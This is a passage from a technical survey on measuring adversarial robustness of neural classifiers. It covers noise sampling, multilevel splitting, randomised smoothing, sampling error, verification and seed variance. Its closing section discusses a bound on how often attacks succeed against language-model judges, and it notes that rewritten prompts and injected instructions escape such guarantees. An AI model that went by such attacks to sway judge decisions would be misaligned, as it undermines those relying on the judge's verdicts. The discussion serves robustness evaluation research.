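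Sampling with larger noise can thus reveal a boundary that sampling with smaller noise would miss. In the earlier example, with the boundary at 0.1, noise with σ = 0.043 causes errors 1% of the time, so a thousand draws would find about ten errors. But those errors lie about 2.4 from the image, well outside a neighbourhood of radius 0.5, so we can use them to infer something about the neighbourhood only if the boundary stays flat from there into the neighbourhood.

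Ford and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the flat model predicts. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than we should expect from the networks' error rates in noise, and that no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

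For two of the images that Sutton and colleagues describe, however, the same formula implies a boundary closer than the attack they found. Random changes of length 19.41 fooled their network on 83 of 2,000 copies of a cat image, which implies a boundary about 0.61 away if it is flat. Their shortest successful attack on that image had a length of 1.94. For the aeroplane, the implied distance is 0.20 and the attack's length was 0.39. Either the attack missed nearer errors, or the boundary bends towards these images. The noise results were a reason to search again on both images.

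Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the region of errors. If a share μ of the noisy copies lies in that region, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as possible for a given μ. In the five networks they tested, the measured distances were close to this limit, so a network with the same error rate in noise could not have kept its noisy copies much farther from errors.

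This theorem concerns the noisy copies and does not limit r(x) at the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies fall outside that sphere, the same share that would cross a flat boundary 0.23 from the image. Most noisy copies are within 0.2 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.7 away from one. Conversely, a very thin region of errors could almost touch the clean image without noticeably changing the error rate.

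Trained networks are seldom that extreme, but some clearly do not fit the flat model. In the CIFAR-10 tests, an adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small worst-case changes but classifies noisy images poorly. At σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When the noise instead corrupted scattered pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

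Ford and colleagues connect this result with earlier evidence that the network had learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. If the threshold is at 0.5, a change of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past it, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 does so about 5% of the time, so dozens of a digit's 784 pixels may flip at once.

Noise tests can still help expose false claims of robustness. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, had seemed to work because they gave attacks misleading gradients. None of those Ford and colleagues tested did better than an ordinary network under Gaussian noise, so this check would have raised doubts before anyone designed a stronger attack. But the MNIST network shows that poor performance in noise does not prove that a defence has failed.

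The method is also much better at detecting a near boundary than at confirming a distant one. After 100,000 draws without an error, the evaluator knows only that μ is below about 0.00003, which puts a flat boundary at least 4σ away. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for a flat boundary to be at a distance greater than 5.

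### Multilevel splitting

To estimate a tiny failure share without assuming a flat boundary, Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a method physicists developed to study rare events. It breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of moderately unlikely ones.

The method needs a measure of how close each point is to failure. For a classifier, this is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label. The difference is zero at the decision boundary.

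1. Draw 10,000 random points from the neighbourhood and calculate this measure at each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the points reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 points again.
4. Move each copy many times in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level or outside the neighbourhood.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived at each stage.

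With the flat boundary at 0.1 and changes of length 0.5, points must have moved at least 0.012 towards the boundary to pass the first level and at least 0.021 to pass the second. The points reach the boundary after about 29 stages, and the product of the shares kept is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. With 1,000 small steps per point at each stage, this takes roughly 300 million evaluations of the network. Plain sampling would need about 5 × 10²⁸ evaluations to find a single failure.

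Webb and colleagues compared splitting with exact verification on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had shown that 172 of the 500 properties they checked could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. The two methods agreed on larger networks wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

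The estimates can show how a network changes during training. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network as it trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The share of the neighbourhood that failed at a radius of 0.3 began to rise after about 20 epochs, so training for the smaller radius eventually stopped improving robustness at the larger one.

Splitting depends on the wrong label's score rising gradually. If the score stays flat until a point enters a narrow spike, the early levels give no information about where the spike is, and the points may never reach it. The small random steps can also fail to spread the copies properly, which biases the estimate.

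When no failures exist, the levels would keep rising towards zero without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. In the MNIST experiment, the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported zero does not rule out a region of failures that an attacker could find very easily. In 784 dimensions, even a box with sides 73% as long as those of the neighbourhood takes up only about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of the neighbourhood's volume.

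### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, turns noise into a certificate by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each and returns the most common label. If the original network gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, where p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps label A for every change with an ℓ2 length below

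R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Since μ = 1 − p_A, this is the same expression as the distance to a flat boundary. The proof bounds how many votes A can lose when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ. A loses the most when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, and every vote for A lies on the side that the noise is moving away from. In that case, A has exactly half of the votes when δ reaches length R. With any other arrangement, A keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the original network's boundary.

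If A gets 99% of the votes, R is 2.33σ. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate p_A from a sample and calculate R from a lower bound that p_A almost certainly exceeds. Suppose that 100,000 noisy copies all receive label A, and the evaluator accepts a 0.001 probability of error. The lower bound is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. No image can receive a larger radius from a sample of this size, so the cap is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. A hundred times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 4.8σ.

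More noise also raises the cap, but it obscures the image. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels, accuracy on noisy test images fell from 90.4% at σ = 0.075 to 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25. A vote over many noisy copies can do better than a single copy, but it cannot recover detail that the noise removes from all of them.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network. A thin region of wrongly labelled inputs at a distance of 0.01 may contain almost none of the noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier can receive a large certified radius while an attacker can still fool the original network with a tiny change. To benefit from the guarantee, a user has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which requires extra computation to take the vote.

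Sutton and colleagues object that certification by noise is inefficient in high dimensions because it may take exponentially many samples to see one misclassified copy. This is a good objection to using noise to search the original network for weaknesses, but a smoothing certificate does not depend on finding one. With the flat boundary at 0.1, noise with a typical length of 0.5 has σ of about 0.009. If all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.034. For a flat boundary, the smoothed and original classifiers assign the same labels, so the certificate also holds for the original, though its radius is only about a third of the true distance to the boundary.

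### Attacks from random directions

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, combine random sampling with attack search. They argue that robust accuracy doesn't reflect partial progress. A defence that removed 99% of the adversarial examples around every image would still have a robust accuracy of 0%. Random sampling alone would find too few adversarial examples to estimate how many there are, so they measure how much freedom to search an attack needs before it finds one, which they call adversarial sparsity.

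Under the ℓ∞ norm, they start at a random corner of the neighbourhood, where every pixel value is ε above or below its original value. They let PGD change only m randomly chosen values and keep the rest fixed. A binary search finds the smallest m at which the attack succeeds, and they average the result over 100 random starts. A higher average means that the attack must be able to change more values to succeed. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255, the average was 57 of the 3,072 values.

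Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack searches only among changes of length ε within a certain angle of a random direction. The score is the smallest angle at which it succeeds. For the flat boundary at 0.1 and changes of length 0.5, where the failure share is 2 × 10⁻²⁹, this angle is about 11.5 degrees. A change needs a component of 0.1 along the normal to reach the boundary, and a change perpendicular to the normal must tilt by an angle whose sine is 0.1/0.5 to gain it. Nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal, so the score depends almost entirely on r(x)/ε.

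Sparsity is therefore closer to a measure of distance than the question in the paper's title suggests, at least when the boundary is nearly flat. Olivier and Raj prove a link between sparsity and the number of adversarial examples, but only if the examples are scattered at random. They acknowledge that the link can fail when adversarial examples cluster on one side of the neighbourhood, as they do beyond a flat boundary.

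In their most surprising result, a smaller adversarially trained network looked harder to attack than a larger one when judged by sparsity, despite its lower robust accuracy. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the larger network had 65.8% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 202, while the smaller one had 47.2% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 277.

A selection effect could explain this reversal, because Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only for the images at which each network is vulnerable. Suppose one network is vulnerable at four images, with sparsity scores of 100, 150, 300 and 400, which average 237.5. A better network has no adversarial examples around the last two images and the same scores at the first two. It is at least as robust at every image, but its average is only 125 because the two highest scores are no longer included. Olivier and Raj suggest the same explanation, that better training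 protects the images that were already hardest to attack.

They also mention the option of giving robust images the highest possible score, 3,072. About 74% of correctly labelled images are robust in the first network and 58% in the second. If the reported sparsities apply to the rest, the new averages are about 2,320 and 1,910, and the networks' order reverses. But robust images contribute nearly all of each total, so the new score is little more than robust accuracy on a different scale. It would be fairer to compare the networks on images at which both are vulnerable.

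This problem does not affect comparisons between networks that are vulnerable at every image. Olivier and Raj tested simple defences that strong attacks reduce to 0% accuracy. JPEG compression raised ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 81, and spatial smoothing raised it to 78, but neither improved sparsity under the ℓ2 norm. They conclude that these defences offer some real protection under the ℓ∞ norm. That may be right, but misleading gradients could also raise the measured sparsity, because an attack hampered by them would need more freedom to succeed. Olivier and Raj used approximate gradients to reduce this risk, but that does not remove it.

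### Training for noise and choosing the noise

PRBench compares adversarial training with methods that train networks on random changes, across seven datasets and ten architectures. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually produced higher robust accuracy and a lower average failure share. The other methods, which were designed to reduce the failure share, kept higher accuracy on clean images, and their results carried over better from training to test images.

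The flat model suggests why adversarial training helps against random noise more than noise training helps against chosen changes. Uniform noise with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.017. For a flat boundary, reducing the failure share from 2.3% to 0.13% only requires the distance to the boundary to grow from 0.035 to 0.052. Training can therefore succeed against this noise without moving the boundary any farther. To withstand chosen changes, adversarial training has to push the boundary much farther away, where random changes seldom reach it.

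Training on noise can still move the boundary a little. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks, whereas Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. The two studies used different tests. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any change up to a length of 5 worked, a limit so large that a boundary could move several times farther away without changing the count.

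All these failure shares depend on the distribution of the noise, which an evaluator rarely knows. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose choosing a set of plausible distributions and reporting the failure share under the worst of them. They represent each distribution as a mixture of Gaussians and train a small network to find the mixture that causes the most errors. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this method gave higher failure shares than the usual types of noise.

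Wang and colleagues prove that the result lies between ordinary probabilistic robustness and worst-case robustness, depending on the chosen set of distributions. If the set contains only uniform noise, the result is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution within the neighbourhood and the choice can differ for each image, the worst one puts all its probability on an adversarial example, and the measure becomes robust accuracy. If the same distribution must be used for all images, the worst choice is a single fixed change, the most effective universal perturbation. The evaluator still has to decide which distributions are plausible. The search can also miss the worst distribution, as an attack can miss an adversarial example, and the reported failure share is then too low.

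### Random faults and adversaries

The failure share is the right quantity to estimate when nobody is choosing the changes to the input. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures per second and sensor noise makes the network mislabel one in a million. The network will make two or three such errors a day, which the designer may find acceptable. An evaluator using plain sampling needs three million draws without a failure to show that p(x) is below one in a million at a single image.

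Because p(x) varies so much between images, a camera pointed at one difficult scene may keep failing even if the average p(x) over many images is low.

Random sampling is also more informative when inputs have few values. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use Gaussian noise to find an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on a network's mean squared error. One of their datasets describes tumours with 30 measurements. A random change five times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it with a probability of about 0.14 in 30 dimensions, compared with 2 × 10⁻²⁹ for a CIFAR-10 image. In 30 dimensions, a few dozen draws would probably find the boundary.

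An adversary who can only add random noise needs 1/p(x) attempts on average to find a failure. That is about 250 attempts if p(x) is 0.4%, and the attack is hopeless if p(x) is 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Webb and colleagues accept that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more. Such an adversary does not need gradients. Someone who sees only labels can start from a picture with a different label, move towards x until the label changes, and then follow the boundary to a closer point. The length of that search depends on the shape of the boundary, and a tiny p(x) does little to prevent it.

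## What tests at sampled inputs show about the whole model

An attack, a certificate or a batch of random draws gives a result for one input. The evidential claim is that we can describe the whole model from enough of these results. We can test this claim first on the robust error, where it holds best.

### How single distances add up

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. A correctly labelled input adds to it exactly when r(x) is at most ε. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* calls the set of these inputs the escape set. The probability that an input drawn from the data falls in that set is the "vulnerable mass" at ε. This is essentially the adversarial frequency of Bastani and colleagues. The theory usually counts only correctly labelled inputs, so clean error must be added to get robust error. If a network labels 90% of inputs correctly and 30% of those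 have r(x) of at most ε, its robust error is 10% plus 0.9 × 30%, or 37%.

As a function of ε, the vulnerable mass is the cumulative distribution of the adversarial distance r(x), and a published robust accuracy gives one point on it. For example, the standard CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues attacked had a robust accuracy of 66.5% at ε = 1/255 and 3.7% at ε = 3/255. If their attack missed few vulnerable images, about 63% of the images have an adversarial distance between those two values. The distances at individual inputs therefore determine the model's robust error at every ε, but not whether a universal perturbation exists.

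The theory also describes how fast the curve rises. In well-behaved regions of the data, raising ε by a small amount t makes a further share of inputs vulnerable, which grows roughly as a power of t. In the ordinary case the power is 1, so doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable share. The power is higher where vulnerability spreads from a small core. For example, if images vary in only two ways, and r(x) is smallest at one image and rises steadily in every direction, then the vulnerable images form a small disc when ε exceeds that smallest distance by t. The disc's area grows as t², so halving t leaves only a quarter as many vulnerable images, and a test set could easily contain none of them. The theory allows several powers within one network, but it does not estimate them for any trained model.

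### Sampling error and attack error

Suppose that an evaluator draws n inputs independently from the data and gets a perfect verdict at each. Hoeffding's inequality states that the measured robust accuracy differs from the true one by more than t with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

The margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 inputs, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the shape of its decision boundary. If the evaluator measures r(x) for each input instead of testing it at one ε, the related Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin for the entire curve at once.

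The margin of error is wider when it has to hold for many models at once. With 10,000 test images, it is about ±2.0 points across all 98 models in the CIFAR-10 category that MeanSparse leads. This assumes that the test images did not influence the design of the models, which is doubtful because researchers have used this public dataset for years.

A larger test set does not correct for adversarial examples that an attack misses. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, which better attacks reduced to 0%. Sampling error with 10,000 images could explain only about 1.4 percentage points of that difference. *Get Global Guarantees* notes that the error from missed examples may differ between models, particularly if one was trained against a similar attack. A ranking based on attacks may then differ from the ranking by true robustness.

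Certificates limit this second error because they give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. With 95% confidence, the true figure lies between the certified share minus t and the share that survives attack plus t. For the MNIST network with 93.32% of digits certified and 93.96% surviving AutoAttack, the range is about 92.0% to 95.3%, and most of it comes from sampling. For networks too large to verify, the lower end would be close to zero, and the attack error could be much larger than the sampling error.

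### Exact verdicts for a whole test set

A complete verifier removes the attack error, but checking thousands of inputs one by one is slow. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) speeds this up by proving several neighbourhoods robust together.

Their verifier, BaVerLy, groups inputs that activate similar units. It follows each input's neighbourhood separately through the first layers and merges the neighbourhoods deeper in the network, where images of the same class tend to have more similar representations. Merging them as regions of images would not work, because even the two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 at some pixel, so a region containing both would also contain a vast number of unrelated images. If the proof for a merged group fails, BaVerLy picks out one suspect neighbourhood, checks it alone and continues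 with the rest.

On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking inputs one by one. At best, it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the time from 24 hours to 6. An evaluator could therefore check about 2.3 times as many inputs in the same time, which would reduce the sampling error by about a third.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state that the verdicts on the listed inputs guarantee nothing about unseen neighbourhoods, and they recommend the approach mainly for comparing networks. They also describe an earlier technique, shared certificates, which stores regions deep inside the network that a verifier has already proved safe. If the bounds for a new input's neighbourhood fall inside a stored region, the proof for that neighbourhood is complete. This reuses earlier proofs, but the verifier still has to check each new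 input.

### A guarantee for an average neighbour

*Get Global Guarantees* proposes a measure called "tower robustness" that applies to untested inputs. It is the probability that a classifier is right when we draw an input from the data and then a point uniformly from its neighbourhood. It equals the average of 1 − p(x) over the data, where p(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong at a point drawn uniformly from the neighbourhood of x.

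The proposed lower bound has two stages. At each test input, a statistical test on random draws decides whether p(x) is at most a chosen tolerance κ, with a probability of error below α. If a share P of inputs pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α).

The bound assumes that every passing input has the largest tolerated failure share and that all other inputs fail completely. With κ and α both at 0.1, the bound cannot exceed 73.6%, even if every input passes. With both at 0.01 and P at 95%, the bound is 92.1%. In tests of six training methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the lower bounds reached up to about 90.6%, while the bound for PGD adversarial training was slightly more than 80%.

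P is the pass rate over the whole data distribution. An evaluator can only estimate it from a test set, so a strict guarantee must also subtract the sampling error. The proof assumes enough draws at every input to keep both kinds of mistake below α, and the number of draws needed grows without limit as p(x) approaches κ.

An evaluator can estimate the same quantity much more simply by drawing one random neighbour of each of 10,000 independent test images and counting how many the network labels correctly. Each draw is labelled correctly with exactly the probability that tower robustness describes, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±1.4 points without κ or α. The two-stage method is more useful for combining noise tests with certificates, because a certified input has p(x) = 0 and counts in full.

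Both methods assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test set and that the noise is uniform. Neither gives much evidence about robustness to an attacker, who can find failures that random noise almost never causes.

### One network or a training recipe

Hoeffding's margin applies to one network with fixed weights. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed produces a different network, which may have a very different robust accuracy.

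Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. They stopped training when accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the frost images. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to certify the same 100 test images for each network in a group, allowing five minutes per image. To see whether a network's result carried over to other images, they correlated the networks' scores on the first 50 images with their scores on the other 50.

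The table shows their results, which are in percentage points except for the correlations. The fifth column gives roughly the largest standard deviation that sampling 100 images would cause if all ten networks had the same true robustness. This column is not from the study.

| Dataset | ε | Average certified | Standard deviation across seeds | From sampling alone | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
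| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.733 |

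The MNIST networks differ in certified robustness by as much as 83 points, although the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points. The steepness of the vulnerable mass curve may explain this. Average certified robustness fell by 59 points as ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If every image were 0.001 farther from the boundary in one network than in another, the first network would score about 30 points higher at 0.007. A difference in distance of only about a seventh of ε could therefore produce most of the spread. The verifier may also contribute. A network can score low because it is fragile or because the proofs take more than five minutes, and the published counts do not separate the two.

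Le and Cao conclude from the low correlations on the frost images that a "lucky" seed may not keep its advantage on unseen data. A simpler explanation is that 50 images are too few to rank networks that are almost equally robust. The sampling error for 50 images is about 7 percentage points, and at most values of ε the frost networks varied hardly more than they would from sampling error alone. With only ten networks, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.311 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79, which is too wide to show whether a seed keeps its advantage.

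They also expect that more test data would not solve the problem. This is right for MNIST, because the differences between the networks are real. But an evaluator would need a larger test set to find out whether the frost networks differ at all.

A score thus describes the tested network, and anyone deploying that network can rely on the score, within its margin of error, however the network became robust. Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the one with the best score, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune and the winning score is partly luck. Their objection applies to the score used to choose the network. A second test on fresh images would remove this selection bias, and on MNIST the chosen network would probably do well again.

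Claims about a training recipe need several seeds. Ten MNIST networks averaged 54.3% at ε = 0.007, with an uncertainty of about ±21 points from the seeds alone. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and found no confidence intervals in any of them. The papers' largest reported gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. If seeds always mattered as much as in the MNIST experiment, a researcher would need about 66 networks per recipe to bring the margin of error on a gain down to 9.85 points.

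That comparison may be too harsh on the 11 papers. Le and Cao trained their own networks without any method for increasing robustness, and they chose values of ε at which scores change quickly. Scores might vary much less between seeds for networks trained to be certifiable. The 11 papers would have to report results for several seeds to show whether they do.

### Chosen inputs and shifted data

Robust accuracy measures how well a model performs when the inputs come from the data and an attacker can only change them. The estimate is much less reassuring if the attacker can also choose the input. If 1,000 random test inputs are all robust, up to 0.3% of the data could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. If the true figure is 0.3%, an attacker who searches another 1,000 inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one vulnerable input. An attacker who isn't limited to realistic inputs can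 always find one, because every classifier with two labels has vulnerable inputs.

Shifted data are still random, but they come from a different distribution than the test set. If 10% of the inputs in use come from a source that the test set lacks, robust accuracy can change by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, however large the test set. It can also change when familiar inputs appear in different proportions. In the adversarially trained network that Nayak and colleagues attacked, accuracy under attack differed almost fourfold between classes, so if a camera mostly photographed the most vulnerable class, the network's robust accuracy would be far below the average. Reporting robust accuracy for each class would let a user recalculate the average for a different mix, but it would not help with kinds of image missing from the test set.

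### The space between test images

A certificate at one input can also prove robustness at nearby inputs. If no change of size up to R alters the classifier's label for x, then the classifier is robust at radius ε at every input within R − ε of x, because the ε-neighbourhood of each such input lies inside the R-neighbourhood of x. But the region this covers is small. With R = 0.3 and ε = 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm, a certificate at an MNIST test digit covers inputs within 0.2 of it. The closest two MNIST test digits are 0.33 apart, so the certificate covers no other test image.

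In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) calculate how much space such neighbourhoods leave uncovered. They assume that realistic images form a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Their attacker may start from any point on the manifold, whether or not it is in a dataset. A robust classifier must therefore be correct everywhere within ε of the manifold, a region they call a tube.

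The simplest manifold is a straight line. If we place balls of radius ε along it so that each touches the next, they cover the whole line. But they fill only part of the region within ε of the line: 79% in two dimensions, 67% in three, and 4.5% in 784. The share is so small in high dimensions because nearly all of the region lies close to its outer surface, and each ball reaches that surface only directly outwards from its centre.

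The gap is much larger for manifolds with more dimensions. For a flat manifold with k dimensions in a space of d dimensions, balls around a regular grid that just covers the manifold fill at most

π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · (√k/2)^k

of the tube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With k = 10 and d = 784, this is about three billionths. The grid itself needs a number of points that grows exponentially with k, so a real test set would cover even less.

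Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that high accuracy in balls around the training data does not imply high accuracy in the tube. This is correct as a statement about what can be proved, because a classifier could do anything outside the balls. But it does not necessarily fail there. Adversarially trained networks, for example, keep some robustness on test images whose neighbourhoods did not appear in training.

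Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. For two parallel flat manifolds, it classifies both tubes correctly with at least 2^(k/2) times fewer training points than a method that guarantees correct labels only in the balls around its training points. With k = 10, that is at least 32 times fewer. The classifier's structure determines how it labels inputs between the samples, so knowing that structure can support conclusions that the sampled neighbourhoods alone cannot.

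Testing a random sample of inputs is enough to estimate a network's average robustness, just as pollsters can estimate how a country will vote from 1,000 people chosen at random. Tests need to cover the whole input space only when the claim is about every input.

Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, searched the uncovered space directly for pairs of images within ε of each other that a network labels differently. Both images can change during the search, so it may end far from where it began, and it needs no correct label. The researchers trained each network with an extra class, "meaningless", for images of random noise. They then ran searches of 100 rounds each from 100 test images and 100 noise images.

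The table shows success rates in percent. The first two result columns are for ordinary PGD attacks, which stay within ε of a fixed image, and the last two are for the version that searches for pairs. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Near test images | Near noise images | Pairs, starting from test images | Pairs, starting from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
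| MNIST, standard training | 29.59 | 49.44 | 99.94 | 100.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 3.88 | 0.00 | 99.50 | 99.58 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 43.92 | 0.00 | 99.71 | 98.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 21.19 | 0.00 | 98.26 | 95.88 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides little or no defence against global attacks. But any network that uses more than one label must have close pairs of inputs with different labels, so no training method could prevent them. The reported success rates are percentages of search rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's pair, so a search that reaches the decision boundary early can succeed in nearly every later round. A rate of 99% therefore does not mean that 99% of inputs are close to the boundary.

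The noise results do show that a sample may reveal little about inputs outside it. The ordinary attack found no adversarial examples near any of 10,000 noise images for the adversarially trained MNIST network. If the attack missed none, fewer than about 0.03% of such images are vulnerable. Yet searches that began at noise images found close pairs with different labels in 99.58% of rounds. Random noise images are almost never near the decision boundary, but a search that can move far from its starting image reaches it easily.

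Some of the pairs matter in practice because they look like real digits, though no dataset contained them. One search on MNIST ended with two nearly identical images that a person might read as an 8, and another ended with two that a person might read as a 4. The network gave the images in each pair different labels. Hu and colleagues show only examples, so we don't know how common such pairs were. To measure that, they could have asked people to label a random selection of the pairs and counted those that everyone read as the same digit.

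### When a change leaves the neighbourhood

Even a perfect estimate of robust accuracy covers only changes inside the neighbourhood. The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves a bound that makes this limit explicit. The bound applies to systems that turn a language model's output into a definite decision, such as a verdict on whether an answer is good.

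Let R be the probability that, for a random input, no change within the neighbourhood alters the decision. For text, the distance that defines a neighbourhood might be the number of characters that differ, or a measure of the difference in meaning. Let V be the vulnerability, which is the probability that a random attack on a random input produces an undesirable output. The theorem states that

V ≤ 1 − R,

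provided that the system never produces undesirable outputs on unaltered inputs and that every attack stays within the neighbourhood.

The bound holds because an attack that turns an acceptable output into an undesirable one must change the decision. If the altered text lies in the neighbourhood, the system is not robust at that input. Successful attacks can therefore occur only at inputs where the system is not robust, which make up a share 1 − R of all inputs. If the system also produces undesirable outputs on a share β of unaltered inputs, the bound becomes β + 1 − R. With R at 90% and β at 2%, at most 12% of attacks succeed.

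The second step fails when an attacker rewrites the prompt or inserts new instructions, because the altered text may be far outside the neighbourhood. A system could keep its decision under every small edit and still change it under every rewritten prompt, so R alone puts no limit on V. Maloyan proposes a curve for these attacks, fitted to measured results, and says it is not a rigorous bound. The curve may help predict the success of attacks similar to those in the data, but it gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

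Enlarging the neighbourhood to include rewritten prompts would not solve the problem. For images, researchers can choose an ε too small to change the correct label, but in text, changing one character can change the correct answer, as with "Is 17 prime?" and "Is 18 prime?". A neighbourhood large enough to contain whole rewritten prompts would also contain requests that a useful model has to respond to differently.
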